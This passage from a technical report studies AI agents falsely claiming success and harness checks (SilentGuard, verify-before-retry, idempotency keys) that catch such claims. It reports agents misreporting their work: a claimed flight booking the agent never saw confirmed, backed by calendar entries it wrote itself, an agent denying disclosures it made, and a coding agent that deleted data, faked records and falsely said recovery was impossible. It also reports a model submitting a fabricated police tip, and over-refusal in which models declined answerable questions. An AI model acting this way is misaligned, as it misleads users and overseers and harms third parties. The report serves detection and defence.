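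The classifier doesn't check the database, so it can't establish whether the refund exists. It can flag a conversation that resembles others that went wrong, which gives the operator a good reason to look up the record. It learns, in part, which tasks tend to fail. The better of the two classifiers scored 0.94 when the same tasks could appear in training and testing, but 0.83 when they could not. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged only 0.66 to 0.70.

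Adapting one of them to a new domain took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. These labels are hard to get for a platform that calls outside plugins, because someone must first find out which of those bookings really existed.

Rewording can also make the classifier miss false successes. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of completion, which turned them into false successes. The classifier gave only 10 of the 50 a probability above 50% of being false successes.

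### Making the agent look before it claims

An agent can also be made to examine its own work before it reports success. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested this in computer-aided design (CAD). Four models wrote code to build 13 mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, from written specifications. Modelling software then measured each part exactly. The study uses "silent failure" for a kind of false success in which the agent declares a part done and the part is a valid solid, but it fails at least one requirement.

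Each model attempted every part three times in each arrangement, which makes 156 attempts per arrangement:

| Arrangement | Silent failures | Claims of "done" that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 22 (14.1%) | 64% |
| Measurements available, but the agent may claim without them | 14 (9.0%) | 68% |
| The agent must see measurements of its final part before claiming | 5 (3.2%) | 96% |
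| A separate checker sees the measurements and decides | 4 (2.6%) | 95.5% |

In the first arrangement, many of the false claims were about code that never produced a valid part, which an engineer would notice immediately. Silent failures, such as a bracket that looks right but has the wrong depth, cause more harm.

In the third arrangement, the harness rejected any "done" that came with new code and showed the agent the measurements of the resulting part before it could finish. The harness never revealed the grader's result, so the agent still had to compare the measurements with the specification. The agents claimed completion in 81% of attempts, down from 98%, and the share of correct parts rose from 64% to 78%.

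The second and third arrangements offered the same measurements, so comparing them shows how much the requirement matters. The drop from 14 silent failures to 5 could be chance (p = 0.056), and one model, Qwen3.7-max, went from none to two. Two of the models also ran the second arrangement three months later than the third. The rise in correct claims from 68% to 96% is much harder to attribute to chance, so the requirement probably made the agents' claims more accurate.

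The separate checker was almost as precise but more timid. It approved only 57% of attempts and held back 11 correct parts.

One L-shaped bracket accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures in the three main arrangements (the table's second row is a supplementary test). Its specification could reasonably mean two different depths, and the engineer who audited the grading chose the other reading. The absolute rates therefore depend heavily on which tasks the researchers included, but even without the bracket, silent failures fell from 16 of 144 attempts to 2 when the agents had to look first.

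An agent can see the measurements and still not act on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a bushing, a cylindrical sleeve, whose hole should have been 30 mm deep. The software reported 15 mm. The model wrote in its final reply that the hole was half the required depth, but still declared the part done with a confidence of 0.60.

CAD is also an unusually favourable setting for checking an agent's work, because the software measures the finished object directly. When an agent books through a plugin, the harness can require it to check the result before claiming success, but the only evidence available may be another message from the same plugin.

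### A flight booking that the agent never saw confirmed

Baek and colleagues describe a run very similar to the Lisbon example. The agent had to book a flight through a web browser and add it to the user's calendar. It could click on things with the browser tool, but had to request a snapshot to see what had changed.

The agent reached the payment page and clicked "Pay". The tool's response included an instruction to take a snapshot, but the agent waited instead, then said it could see a message saying the payment was complete. No tool output contained this message. When the agent later got a snapshot, the browser was still on the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details.

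The agent then created two calendar entries with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. Anyone who checked the calendar afterwards would have found apparent support for the claim in entries the agent had written itself.

This is one run, and Baek and colleagues don't give a rate for such claims. It also comes from the only scenario in which agents sometimes remarked that they were in a simulation, and an agent that suspects this may take less care over whether a payment went through. The same evaluation found other mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did:

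- An agent handling a refund told the customer about internal risk flags, then reported that it had not revealed them.
- In a few runs, agents sent onboarding emails to addresses they had guessed, and made the same wrong guess six times. The email tool may well report such a message as sent, but the new employee will not receive it.

A platform could catch the first of these from its own log, and the second by comparing the address with the staff database. For the flight, it could compare the claim with the last snapshot, which would show that the agent had no evidence for the booking, but not whether the airline had taken the money.

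### Incidents on real systems

Benchmarks measure how often agents are wrong about their actions in artificial tasks, but there is much less evidence about ordinary use. A system card, the report a developer publishes about a model, would be a natural place to give a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes fabrication among its examples of the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, but examples don't show how common fabrication is.

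METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, also cannot show how often agents are wrong, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each case. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. The catalogue covers deliberate conduct, so it would exclude an agent that sincerely believes a failed booking went through.

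Individual incidents can still show how the errors arise. In July 2025, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move a project's files into a new folder. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the previous one. This was a false success in the middle of a task, and checking the directory before the first move would have revealed it.

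Replit's coding agent made a different mistake in the same month. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells the story from a report in *Fortune*. An entrepreneur had spent eight days building software with the agent on top of a database of business contacts. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records. It also created 4,000 fake user records, which Huang says it did to cover the damage. When the entrepreneur asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him he could not.

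The user had not requested the deletion. The agent also said that recovery was impossible when it would have worked. This is the reverse of a false success, and it can be just as harmful, because a user who believes the agent may stop trying to recover the data.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was a police page with a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The law professor Anat Lior points out in PhillyVoice that the page described no suspect.

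The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Some coverage suggests that the model sent the form by mistake. *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, a UA.News article relaying an Ars Technica report, cites Anthropic's explanation that the model was told to fill in forms without submitting them, but in several cases submitted them because it expected another confirmation page.

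An expected confirmation page probably doesn't explain the tip. The Pulse of NH quotes Anthropic's report, which lists what the model must not do, including logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but says the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. The explanation fits that incident much better.

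The tip is therefore poor evidence of false success, because a check would have confirmed that the submission had worked. The model may have known that it had submitted the form. It fabricated the content, apparently as a sample for a practice task, and sent it to real people who had not agreed to take part.

If the explanation about the confirmation page is right, the agent filling in the government forms misjudged what its own click would do. An agent that expects one more page will report that it stopped before submitting, even though the agency already has the form.

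## Can returned data be checked before the model uses it?

Models often repeat a false result even when their reasoning shows that they doubted it, so a platform may do better to test the result first. The harness can run a check, send further queries of its own and decide what to pass on. For data such as the $420 fare, there are five main kinds of check:

| Check | What the harness compares | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
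|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The response with a declared format | The fare arrives as the word "unavailable" | A fare of $420 for a $360 seat |
| Plausible range | A value with set or learned limits | A fare of −$5 | The same false $420 |
| Agreement with the request | The returned records with what the model asked for | A flight on 4 May | A cheaper flight missing from the list |
| Invariants across queries | Several responses from the same service | A "non-stop" filter that the service ignored | An error that runs through all the responses |
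| Independent source | The response with somebody else's records | An invented fare | An error that both sources share |

The checks further down the table can detect subtler faults, but they take more work. A schema check needs no extra query, and MCP clients have had a standard way to run one since June 2025, when Model Context Protocol (2025) added structured tool output to the specification. A range check takes only slightly more work, but the platform has to choose the limits, and a range narrow enough to catch a $60 markup would also reject genuine bargains.

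The harness needs the records themselves to check that they match the request. It can compare the date of each flight in a list with the requested date, but if a service returns only a number, such as "45 matching samples", the harness cannot check whether those samples fit the requested filter.

A model can also treat a passed check as covering more than it did. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool for verifying evidence and concluded that the timestamps were verified and in full alignment. The events were physically impossible, but the tool did not test for that.

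### How can a service's own answers expose an error?

Dip and colleagues, who found silent failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs, built a harness called SilentGuard to catch them. Its central check is an invariant for counts. If a service applies its filters correctly, then

*N*(*A* ∧ *B*) + *N*(*A* ∧ ¬*B*) = *N*(*A*),

where *N* is the count the service returns, *A* and *B* are conditions, and ¬*B* means "not *B*". The agent asks only for the first count, and the harness requests the other two.

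Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, 45 of them from the liver, and an agent asks how many human liver samples there are. The table shows what the harness would get from a correct service and from several faulty ones.

| What the service does | Human, liver | Human, not liver | Human | Does the identity hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | Yes: 45 + 75 = 120 |
| Ignores the liver filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | No: 120 + 120 = 240 |
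| Adds one to every count | 46 | 76 | 121 | No: 46 + 76 = 122 |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No: 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Ignores the word "not" | 45 | 45 | 120 | No: 45 + 45 = 90 |
| Includes 12 samples labelled "liver tumour" | 57 | 63 | 120 | Yes: 57 + 63 = 120 |
| Counts every record twice | 90 | 150 | 240 | Yes: 90 + 150 = 240 |

The harness can detect some errors without having the right answer, such as when two values of 120 are reported to total 120. Software testers have used this kind of reasoning on databases for years. In *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, Zhang and Rigger (2025) replaced part of a query with a constant of equal value, which should leave the result unchanged. They found 24 bugs that could silently produce wrong results in five mature database systems.

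The last two services in the table return wrong answers but pass the check because their errors are consistent. The error involving tumour samples might be accidental, if the service matches any label that begins with "liver". A service could also be designed to make such errors deliberately. Dip and colleagues built one that inflated its counts and adjusted its other answers to preserve the identity, and the check caught it at most 2.8% of the time. A travel plugin that adds $60 to every fare would likewise pass any comparison among its own fares.

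The service that ignores "not" has the opposite problem. Its count of 45 is correct, but the identity fails because the harness's own query returned the wrong count. A failed identity therefore proves that at least one of the three counts is wrong, but not necessarily the one the agent wants.

The harness also has to repeat the test for each condition. Suppose the catalogue has another 280 samples from animals, 105 of them from the liver, and the service ignores the species filter instead. It then returns 150 for human liver samples, 250 for human samples from other tissues and 400 for all human samples. The first two counts add up to the third, so the error appears only when the harness negates "human". The service then returns 150 for human liver samples, 150 for non-human liver samples and 150 for all liver samples, although the first two should add up to the third.

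Even a correct service can fail the test if some records are incomplete. Suppose five of the 120 human samples have no tissue recorded. *No More Nulls!* (2023) explains that in SQL, the usual database query language, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false, so the database leaves the record out. The query for "not liver" then returns 70, which added to the 45 liver samples gives 115 instead of 120. Another query for samples with no recorded tissue would account for the missing five, but SilentGuard doesn't send one. A correct service can also fail if the totals change between queries. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, which is encouraging, but 25 is a small sample.

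### Simpler checks on real services

Two simpler checks catch ignored filters. The value-swap check repeats a query with a different value, such as "kidney" instead of "liver", and flags the filter as possibly ignored if the count stays the same. It flagged 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that real APIs had ignored. The parameter check compares the parameter names in a request with the service's published list and rejects any unknown name before the request is sent.

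The parameter check was the most useful on real services. Dip and colleagues gave seven open models documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. The models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without protection, 21.3% with SilentGuard and 21.0% with the parameter check alone. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 70% with either protection, because a model that learns its filter name is invalid can usually find the right one.

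When the researchers instead gave the wrong date format for a valid parameter of iNaturalist, the wildlife database, the parameter check did not help, and every answer was wrong. SilentGuard, which also swaps values, reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. In most of the remaining cases, the agent replied that it could not determine the count.

Some kinds of query don't allow exact checks. In the documentation of 13 public APIs, Dip and colleagues found that all 43 operations that search or list records allowed at least one exact check, but only 5 of the 16 that look up a single record by its identifier did. In the flight example, a search for fares can be checked because the cheapest non-stop flight can't cost less than the cheapest flight overall, but a request for the price of one numbered offer returns a single number with no other result to compare it with.

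### What should the harness do with a result that fails?

SilentGuard first resends a query whose result fails the check, in case the fault was temporary. If the second attempt fails too, the harness strips the number out of the response and tells the agent either to try another query or to admit that it has no reliable figure. The harness sends back any final answer based on a figure that hasn't passed the check, at most twice, and after that it answers "cannot be determined" itself.

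Dip and colleagues ran a controlled comparison to test whether such strictness is necessary. Seven open models had to count how many of the 400 records in a catalogue matched two or three conditions. The service returned only totals, and in the faulty runs it repeated one of six faults on every call, such as ignoring a filter or treating "and" as "or".

| What the harness did after a failed check | Wrong answers under faults | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without faults |
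|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it, with a prompt allowing "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone barely helped, although the agents took some notice of it. When they were given an earlier version, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still tended to give a number because the task asked for one.

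Dip and colleagues distinguish evidence that the result is wrong, permission to give no answer, and enforcement by the harness. Permission without evidence left 73.3% of answers wrong, since an agent with no reason to doubt a count will give it as the answer. Enforcement without evidence left 70.8% wrong, because a judge model had to decide which counts to block by reading the responses, where a false count looks like a true one. When the same judge could also read the results of the harness's extra queries and block the counts it distrusted, only 6.1% of answers were wrong. When it had that evidence but could only advise the agent, 71.2% were wrong.

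The experiment can't show how well enforcement works without permission to answer "cannot be determined", because SilentGuard's own messages offer that answer. It does show that removing the bad number matters. In another version, the harness accepted only checked counts but left the count that failed visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these came from agents that rewrote their query until some version passed, then reported its result even though it answered a different question.

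More capable models need the protection too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs without protection and in none with SilentGuard. Warnings worked much better on Sol than on the open models. It was wrong in 11.3% of faulty runs with a warning, and in 2.3% when it also had permission to abstain. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were still wrong 35.9% and 45.1% of the time with both the warning and the permission. All three models ran on the internal platform of Genentech, the biotechnology company where some of the researchers work. Genentech does not release the logs, so outsiders can't check these figures against them.

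When the three GPT-5.6 models ran the check themselves, they gave a wrong count in only 4.5% of faulty runs, but their correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. They apparently refused to answer most of the time. With SilentGuard, they answered 98.1% of the fault-free tasks correctly.

### What does withholding cost?

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In the faulty runs, the open models' share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the service that ignored "not", where the harness withheld the count even though it was right.

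Zhang and colleagues found that agents can do worse with misleading search results than with none, so a harness that withheld such results would probably help them. Withholding a bad answer may help even an agent that has other ways to continue.

The 1.7% also depends on the choice of faults, since the check can detect all six types. Dip and colleagues wrote six more types after they had finalized the method, and ran the harness without a model. On these, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. I think 24.5% is the better guide to an unfamiliar service, though nobody has measured how common these faults are.

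Alternatively, when a check fails, the harness can try to repair the count automatically by calculating it another way, and release the new figure if that method passes its own check. This worked very well on the original faults, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. On the new faults, 47.2% were wrong, including 49 counts that the harness had marked as verified. One of these faults made part of the database time out. Without any protection, the count was still right in 16 of 36 tasks with this fault, but with repair it was right in only 2, because the harness had replaced correct counts with wrong ones and marked them as verified.

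Whether to withhold or repair depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Say a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *λ* points, and "cannot be determined" scores zero. Withholding then beats repair on the original faults only if *λ* is above about 44, but on the new faults whenever *λ* is above 0.8. A platform that doesn't know which faults it will meet should therefore withhold, unless wrong answers do very little harm.

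These figures all assume that a fault has occurred. To compare methods in a mixture of good and bad calls, Dip and colleagues calculate coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If one call in four is faulty, the results for the open models and the original faults are:

| Method | Coverage | Risk | Per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
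| No guard | 90% | 24.6% | About 680 correct and 220 wrong answers |
| Judge that advises the agent | 91% | 24.0% | About 690 correct and 220 wrong answers |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% | About 645 correct and 20 wrong answers |

Most of the answers lost when coverage fell from 90% to 67% were wrong. SilentGuard prevents about 200 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and loses about 35 correct ones. The 25% fault rate is an assumption. At a lower rate there would be fewer wrong answers to prevent, and the main drawback would be the extra queries. SilentGuard sends up to six for each filtered count, and its faulty runs took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 without protection. Testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure catches as many faults with 2.3 extra queries per faulty result.

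### Warnings based on learned rules

Many tools offer no exact invariant, so a harness has to learn from examples what normal results look like. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah's program collected rules that held in every result it examined from fault-free runs, for example that a price is positive, that a returned flight number equals the one requested, or that one date never comes before another. When a new result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and attaches a warning with a list of tools the agent could use instead. If a temperature arrives as text rather than a number, the list might include a second weather service.

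A learned rule can flag correct data, such as a fare in euros when every example was priced in dollars. SilentGuard uses the same kind of rules for tools without exact checks, so it only warns when a rule fails, unless the rule's estimated false-alarm rate is 1% or less, in which case it withholds the result. It estimates this rate as 1/(*n* + 2) for a rule that held in all *n* examples, so withholding a result takes at least 98 examples. No rule in the experiments had more than 52, so none met this threshold.

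Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the warnings on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with injected faults. Four models completed 10.9% of the tasks without warnings and 28.1% with them. The list of alternative tools seems to account for the improvement. When every result carried a general caution but no list, the agents did no better than with no warning. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Naming the broken rule made no detectable difference, although the test could have missed an effect of less than about 18 points.

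The monitors did much worse in the tests by Dip and colleagues, where 72.2% of counts were still wrong. Their rules fired in only 3.5% of faulty runs, compared with 6.2% of fault-free runs. They missed false counts because a value such as 120 is positive, has the right type and breaks no pattern. In ToolMaze, by contrast, many faults are visible in the value, and another tool can often do the same job. A list of tools also helped in the counting tasks once the harness had better evidence. Adding the list to the count check's warning reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%, but only 9.8% of answers were correct, so the agents mostly used the list to find out that they should give up.

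A simpler detector, which relied on a tool's published schema, caught 55% of the hidden faults in an early ToolMaze test and raised false alarms on 18% of good results. The learned rules later caught 79.6% and raised false alarms on 1.4%. This improvement may not help agents finish more tasks. In a direct comparison, agents completed 25 of 80 tasks with the learned rules, 21 with the schema-based detector and 13 with neither, and the difference between the two detectors could easily be chance.

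Detection also fell to about 46% for faults that someone unfamiliar with the rules had modelled on real incidents. The monitors caught none of the eight truncated results in either of two test runs, and truncated data was the fault that most often led agents to fabricate. A platform therefore shouldn't count on learned rules to catch it.

### Do independent sources really disagree independently?

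Detecting a plugin that is consistently wrong requires a source outside the plugin's control, such as an airline's own site for flight data. However, agreement between sources is weak evidence if they got the information from the same place.

Suppose three travel sites each show a wrong fare 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.02³ of cases, or 8 in a million, and even then they would rarely show the same wrong fare. If all three copy one feed that is wrong 2% of the time, they agree on a wrong fare in 2% of cases, and checking ten more sites that use the same feed would not lower that rate.

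Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested an extreme case of shared error. Four detection tools labelled network traffic as harmless or as some kind of attack, and Zhang made three of them return the same wrong label. A majority vote was wrong every time, and small open models that read all four reports were right in at most 13% of cases. Zhang's remedy was to compare the raw traffic, which the tools could not alter, with known examples. With this evidence, the models were right in 84% to 88% of cases.

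The comparison with known examples was right in every test case when used alone, so the models would have done better by relying only on it. When Zhang added errors to that comparison, the errors carried over into the verdicts. A second source therefore has to be accurate as well as independent. When at most one tool was corrupted, counting the imperfect comparison as one more vote worked better than letting it overrule the others.

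Honest sources also often disagree. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared 2011 data from 38 websites with flight information and 55 with share prices. It found more than one value for 70% of the items examined, and attributed about half of the conflicts to ambiguity, 20% to out-of-date data and 30% to mistakes. More than half of the sources gave the correct value for only 70% of items. Some sites shared data with each other, often of low quality, and even well-known sites such as Orbitz had gaps and errors.

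The data is old and covers departure times and gates rather than fares, but the same difficulty exists with fares today. Two sites can show different fares for the same seat because one includes a suitcase or because the price changed a minute ago. A harness that withheld every fare on which two sources disagreed would often withhold correct ones. Models can be too cautious in the same way. One model in Zhang's study declined to decide in 63% of the cases where uncorrupted tools disagreed, although simple statistical rules resolved at least 99% of them correctly.

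More elaborate methods weigh each source by its past accuracy and give less weight to copied data. On average, the methods that Li, Dong and colleagues tested found the correct value for 96% of items. They worked well only with accurate information about which sources were reliable and which copied from each other. Without it, they could make the results worse. A platform may not have this information, since a travel plugin doesn't have to disclose where it gets its fares.

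Some facts have no second source. Only the plugin's operator may know how many seats it has reserved for its own customers, or what discount it has negotiated with the airline. The airline's public price of $480 does not show that the plugin's $420 is false, because both offers may be real. No one can look up later what the fare was at noon unless somebody recorded it. In these cases the assistant can still tell the user that the plugin quoted $420, which the platform's log supports, instead of presenting $420 as the fare.

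## How can an action be confirmed, and when is it safe to retry?

When a booking request times out, the harness can send it again and risk buying a second ticket, or give up and risk leaving the traveller without one. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose a method called verify-before-retry, in which the harness reads the state of the world after an unclear response and repeats the action only if it did not take effect.

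### Verify-before-retry, step by step

The method is a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool call, and the model itself does not change. For the flight to Lisbon it would work like this:

1. The wrapper sends the booking request with an idempotency key.
2. It classifies the response. A clear success or a clear refusal goes straight back to the agent, while a timeout counts as ambiguous.
3. After an ambiguous response, it waits, so that a slow booking has time to appear.
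4. It runs a verifier, a read-only query that tests whether the postcondition holds.
5. If the answer is "true", it reports success. If the answer is "false", it sends the request again with the same key. If the answer is "unknown", it waits and checks again, up to a fixed number of times.

The verifier needs to be able to return "unknown" because an empty list of reservations may be out of date. If new bookings take two minutes to appear, according to the airline's documentation, an empty list after ten seconds means "unknown". A query that times out also means "unknown".

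The published algorithm has two weaknesses. If the answer is still "unknown" at the last check, the wrapper reports a failure, so the agent may tell the user that no booking exists when one might. Reporting the uncertainty would be better. The wrapper also runs the verifier only after an ambiguous response, so it accepts "booked" from a plugin that reserved only half of the trip, or none of it. A platform should probably verify expensive actions, such as buying a plane ticket, whatever the response, because doing so takes only one more query.

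### What should the verifier look for?

"A booking exists" is too weak a postcondition for the flight. If the user already has a ticket to Lisbon for June, the verifier will find it and return "true", and the harness will never book the flight in May. Adding the passenger, route, date and price to the postcondition fixes this, but the verifier could still accept an identical ticket that the user bought on the airline's website this morning. The harness can avoid this by attaching its own identifier to the order. The payment company Stripe recommends this in *Advanced error handling* so that developers can match a payment to their own records.

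A strict postcondition carries a different risk. Suppose the airline issued the right ticket but charged $421 because of a rounding difference. One clause fails, so the postcondition is false, and a harness that follows the rule literally will buy another ticket. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that overly strict verifiers can trigger wrong retries, though their warning concerns slow updates. A false postcondition can mean either that nothing happened or that the action was only partly completed. Retrying makes sense only if nothing happened. A half-finished booking needs a repair, such as adding the missing return flight to the existing reservation.

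### Does it work?

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks. In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to enter an invoice and mark it as recorded. Each cell of the table is based on 25 runs.

| Task | Fault level | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper |
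|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The drop in duplicates at high fault rates is too large to be due to chance. The paper claims a significant reduction in every setting, but its p-values for the customer task are 0.050 at the low fault level and 0.062 at the medium level.

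A bigger problem is that the baseline prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking anything and to leave out idempotency keys. The 72% and 76% therefore show how much damage blind retries do, but are weak evidence of how an agent allowed to use its own judgment would perform.

The customer task also shows that a weak postcondition can hide a fault. With the wrapper, every run at the high fault level counted as a success, but 20% of them contained a duplicate. The published postcondition for this task checks only the customer's status and activation time, so a run that sent the customer two welcome messages would still pass.

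In a separate test on the customer task, blind retries succeeded in about 58% of runs, with duplicates in about 42%. The rates were about 80% and 20% for checking without ever retrying, and about 72% and 28% for the full method. Checking alone did about as well as the full method, probably because the simulated timeouts happened after the service had received the request, so there was often nothing to retry. Never retrying would do worse on a network that also loses requests before they reach the service.

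Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, tested newer models on a larger simulation, with six services and 25,930 runs. When a service completed an action but its reply was lost, six leading models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. They had no wrapper, but they usually checked before retrying. But Li's instructions included a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that an immediate check can resolve.

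Li also rebuilt the verify-before-retry wrapper without the keys. This version changed the duplicate rates of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by two percentage points or less, and lowered the rate of a weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, from 40% to 35%. Automatic blind retries, which many software libraries perform by default, raised the rates of all four models to about 50%. The wrapper is therefore a large improvement over blind retries, but only a modest one over a recent model that already checks.

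### When the first request is late

The leading models did much worse when the original request was still pending. In these runs, the harness reported a timeout, but the service carried out the request 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs.

Li proves that no amount of checking is enough to solve this. Suppose a booking request times out and the harness then finds an empty list of reservations. The network may have lost the request, or the request may be in a queue and the airline will issue the ticket in ten minutes. The harness gets the same results in both cases during those ten minutes. If it would book again after five minutes when the request is lost, it will also book again when the request is only late, and the traveller will get two tickets.

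More generally, suppose a harness always completes a lost booking within time *T*, and new bookings take time *λ* to appear in the list. The harness will then create a duplicate whenever the original request takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout. The proof assumes that the service doesn't accept idempotency keys and that repeating the action has a further effect.

The harness can escape if the airline guarantees that it will act on a request within some time *Δ* or not at all. It can then wait for *Δ* + *λ*, read the list, and trust an empty result. Li measured how well this works with two kinds of delay, a fixed 90 seconds and a random delay between 40 seconds and two hours:

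| What the harness did | Exactly one effect, fixed delay | Exactly one effect, random delay | Average time per task, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left it to the agent | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Assumed a limit of 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Assumed a limit of 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Assumed a limit of 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Left it to the agent, but every service accepted keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

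Waiting works very well if the limit is short and known. Li chose the random delays, so the percentages would be different for a real airline, but a harness without a known limit would still have to rely on a guess.

Agents that decided on their own to wait usually didn't wait long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending the request produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the documented lag, but they counted it from the error message. If an email goes out 90 seconds late and the "Sent" folder is two minutes behind, the email appears in the folder only after three and a half minutes.

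### Idempotency keys

A key works better than waiting because the late original and the retry both include it, so the service carries out whichever arrives first and ignores the other. When Li made all the simulated services accept keys, the agents used keys in 98% of the runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

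A key also helps when the network delivers one request twice. The agent still receives a normal success message, so it has no reason to check anything.

The choice of key matters. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs as

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, payload, time bucket),

where the payload is the content of the request and the time bucket is the current time rounded to some interval. Suppose the interval is ten minutes. A booking sent at 11:59 and repeated at 12:01 falls into two buckets and gets two keys, so the service treats it as two orders. A repeat after two minutes has a 20% chance of crossing a boundary like this. Their wrapper passes one key to all of its own attempts, which avoids the problem within a single call. But the key may change if the model makes the call again later, or if the harness restarts and recalculates it. The model may also write "ORD" where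 it first wrote "Chicago", which changes the payload and therefore the key.

The formula can also merge two orders that the user meant to be separate. If someone buys a $50 airline voucher at 11:52 and an identical one at 11:55, both requests get the same key. The service returns the result of the first purchase again, and the user ends up with one voucher and two success messages. A longer interval makes this more likely, but a shorter one makes a retry more likely to get a new key.

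As a partial alternative, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) calculates the key from selected fields of the request and recognises repeats for 24 hours by default. This avoids bucket boundaries, but two identical vouchers bought on the same day would still share a key unless a selected field differed.

Stripe's rules avoid both problems by tying the key to one intended operation. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* suggests a long random string, and its error-handling guide also allows a key based on something like the ID of a shopping cart. The developer stores the key and sends it with every attempt, even after a restart. If a request reuses a key with different contents, Stripe returns an error. An agent platform could do the same by creating a new random key each time the user approves a purchase and keeping it until that purchase is settled.

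Keys expire, though. Under the first version of its API, Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, and after that the same key may start a new payment. Chargebee, a billing service, keeps them for only 30 minutes, according to its documentation page *Idempotent requests*. A retry after an hour would therefore be safe with Stripe but might bill the customer twice with Chargebee.

A key may also prevent a second payment without revealing whether there was a first. If a request fails with status 500, the code for a server error, this version of Stripe's API saves the error and returns it to every retry with the same key. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as undetermined and to look up the payment. (The second version of the API tries to finish the failed work instead.)

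Whether a retry is safe therefore depends mostly on what the service promises:

| Situation | Is it safe to send the request again? |
|---|---|
| The service rejected the request before acting on it | Yes, after correcting the request |
| Timeout, and the service still remembers the key | Yes, with the same key and the same contents |
| Timeout, and the key may have expired | No, someone must first find out what happened |
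| Timeout, no keys, but a guaranteed processing limit | Yes, if a read after the limit and the lag shows nothing |
| Timeout, no keys and no limit | Never with certainty |

A travel plugin also has to pass the harness's key on to the airline. Otherwise, the plugin could use the key to discard a repeated request from the harness, but still send the airline two orders if its own request to the airline timed out.

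### When the harness can't read the state or undo the action

Some services have no list of past actions to read, and some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible. The options that remain all depend on what the plugin's developer has built:

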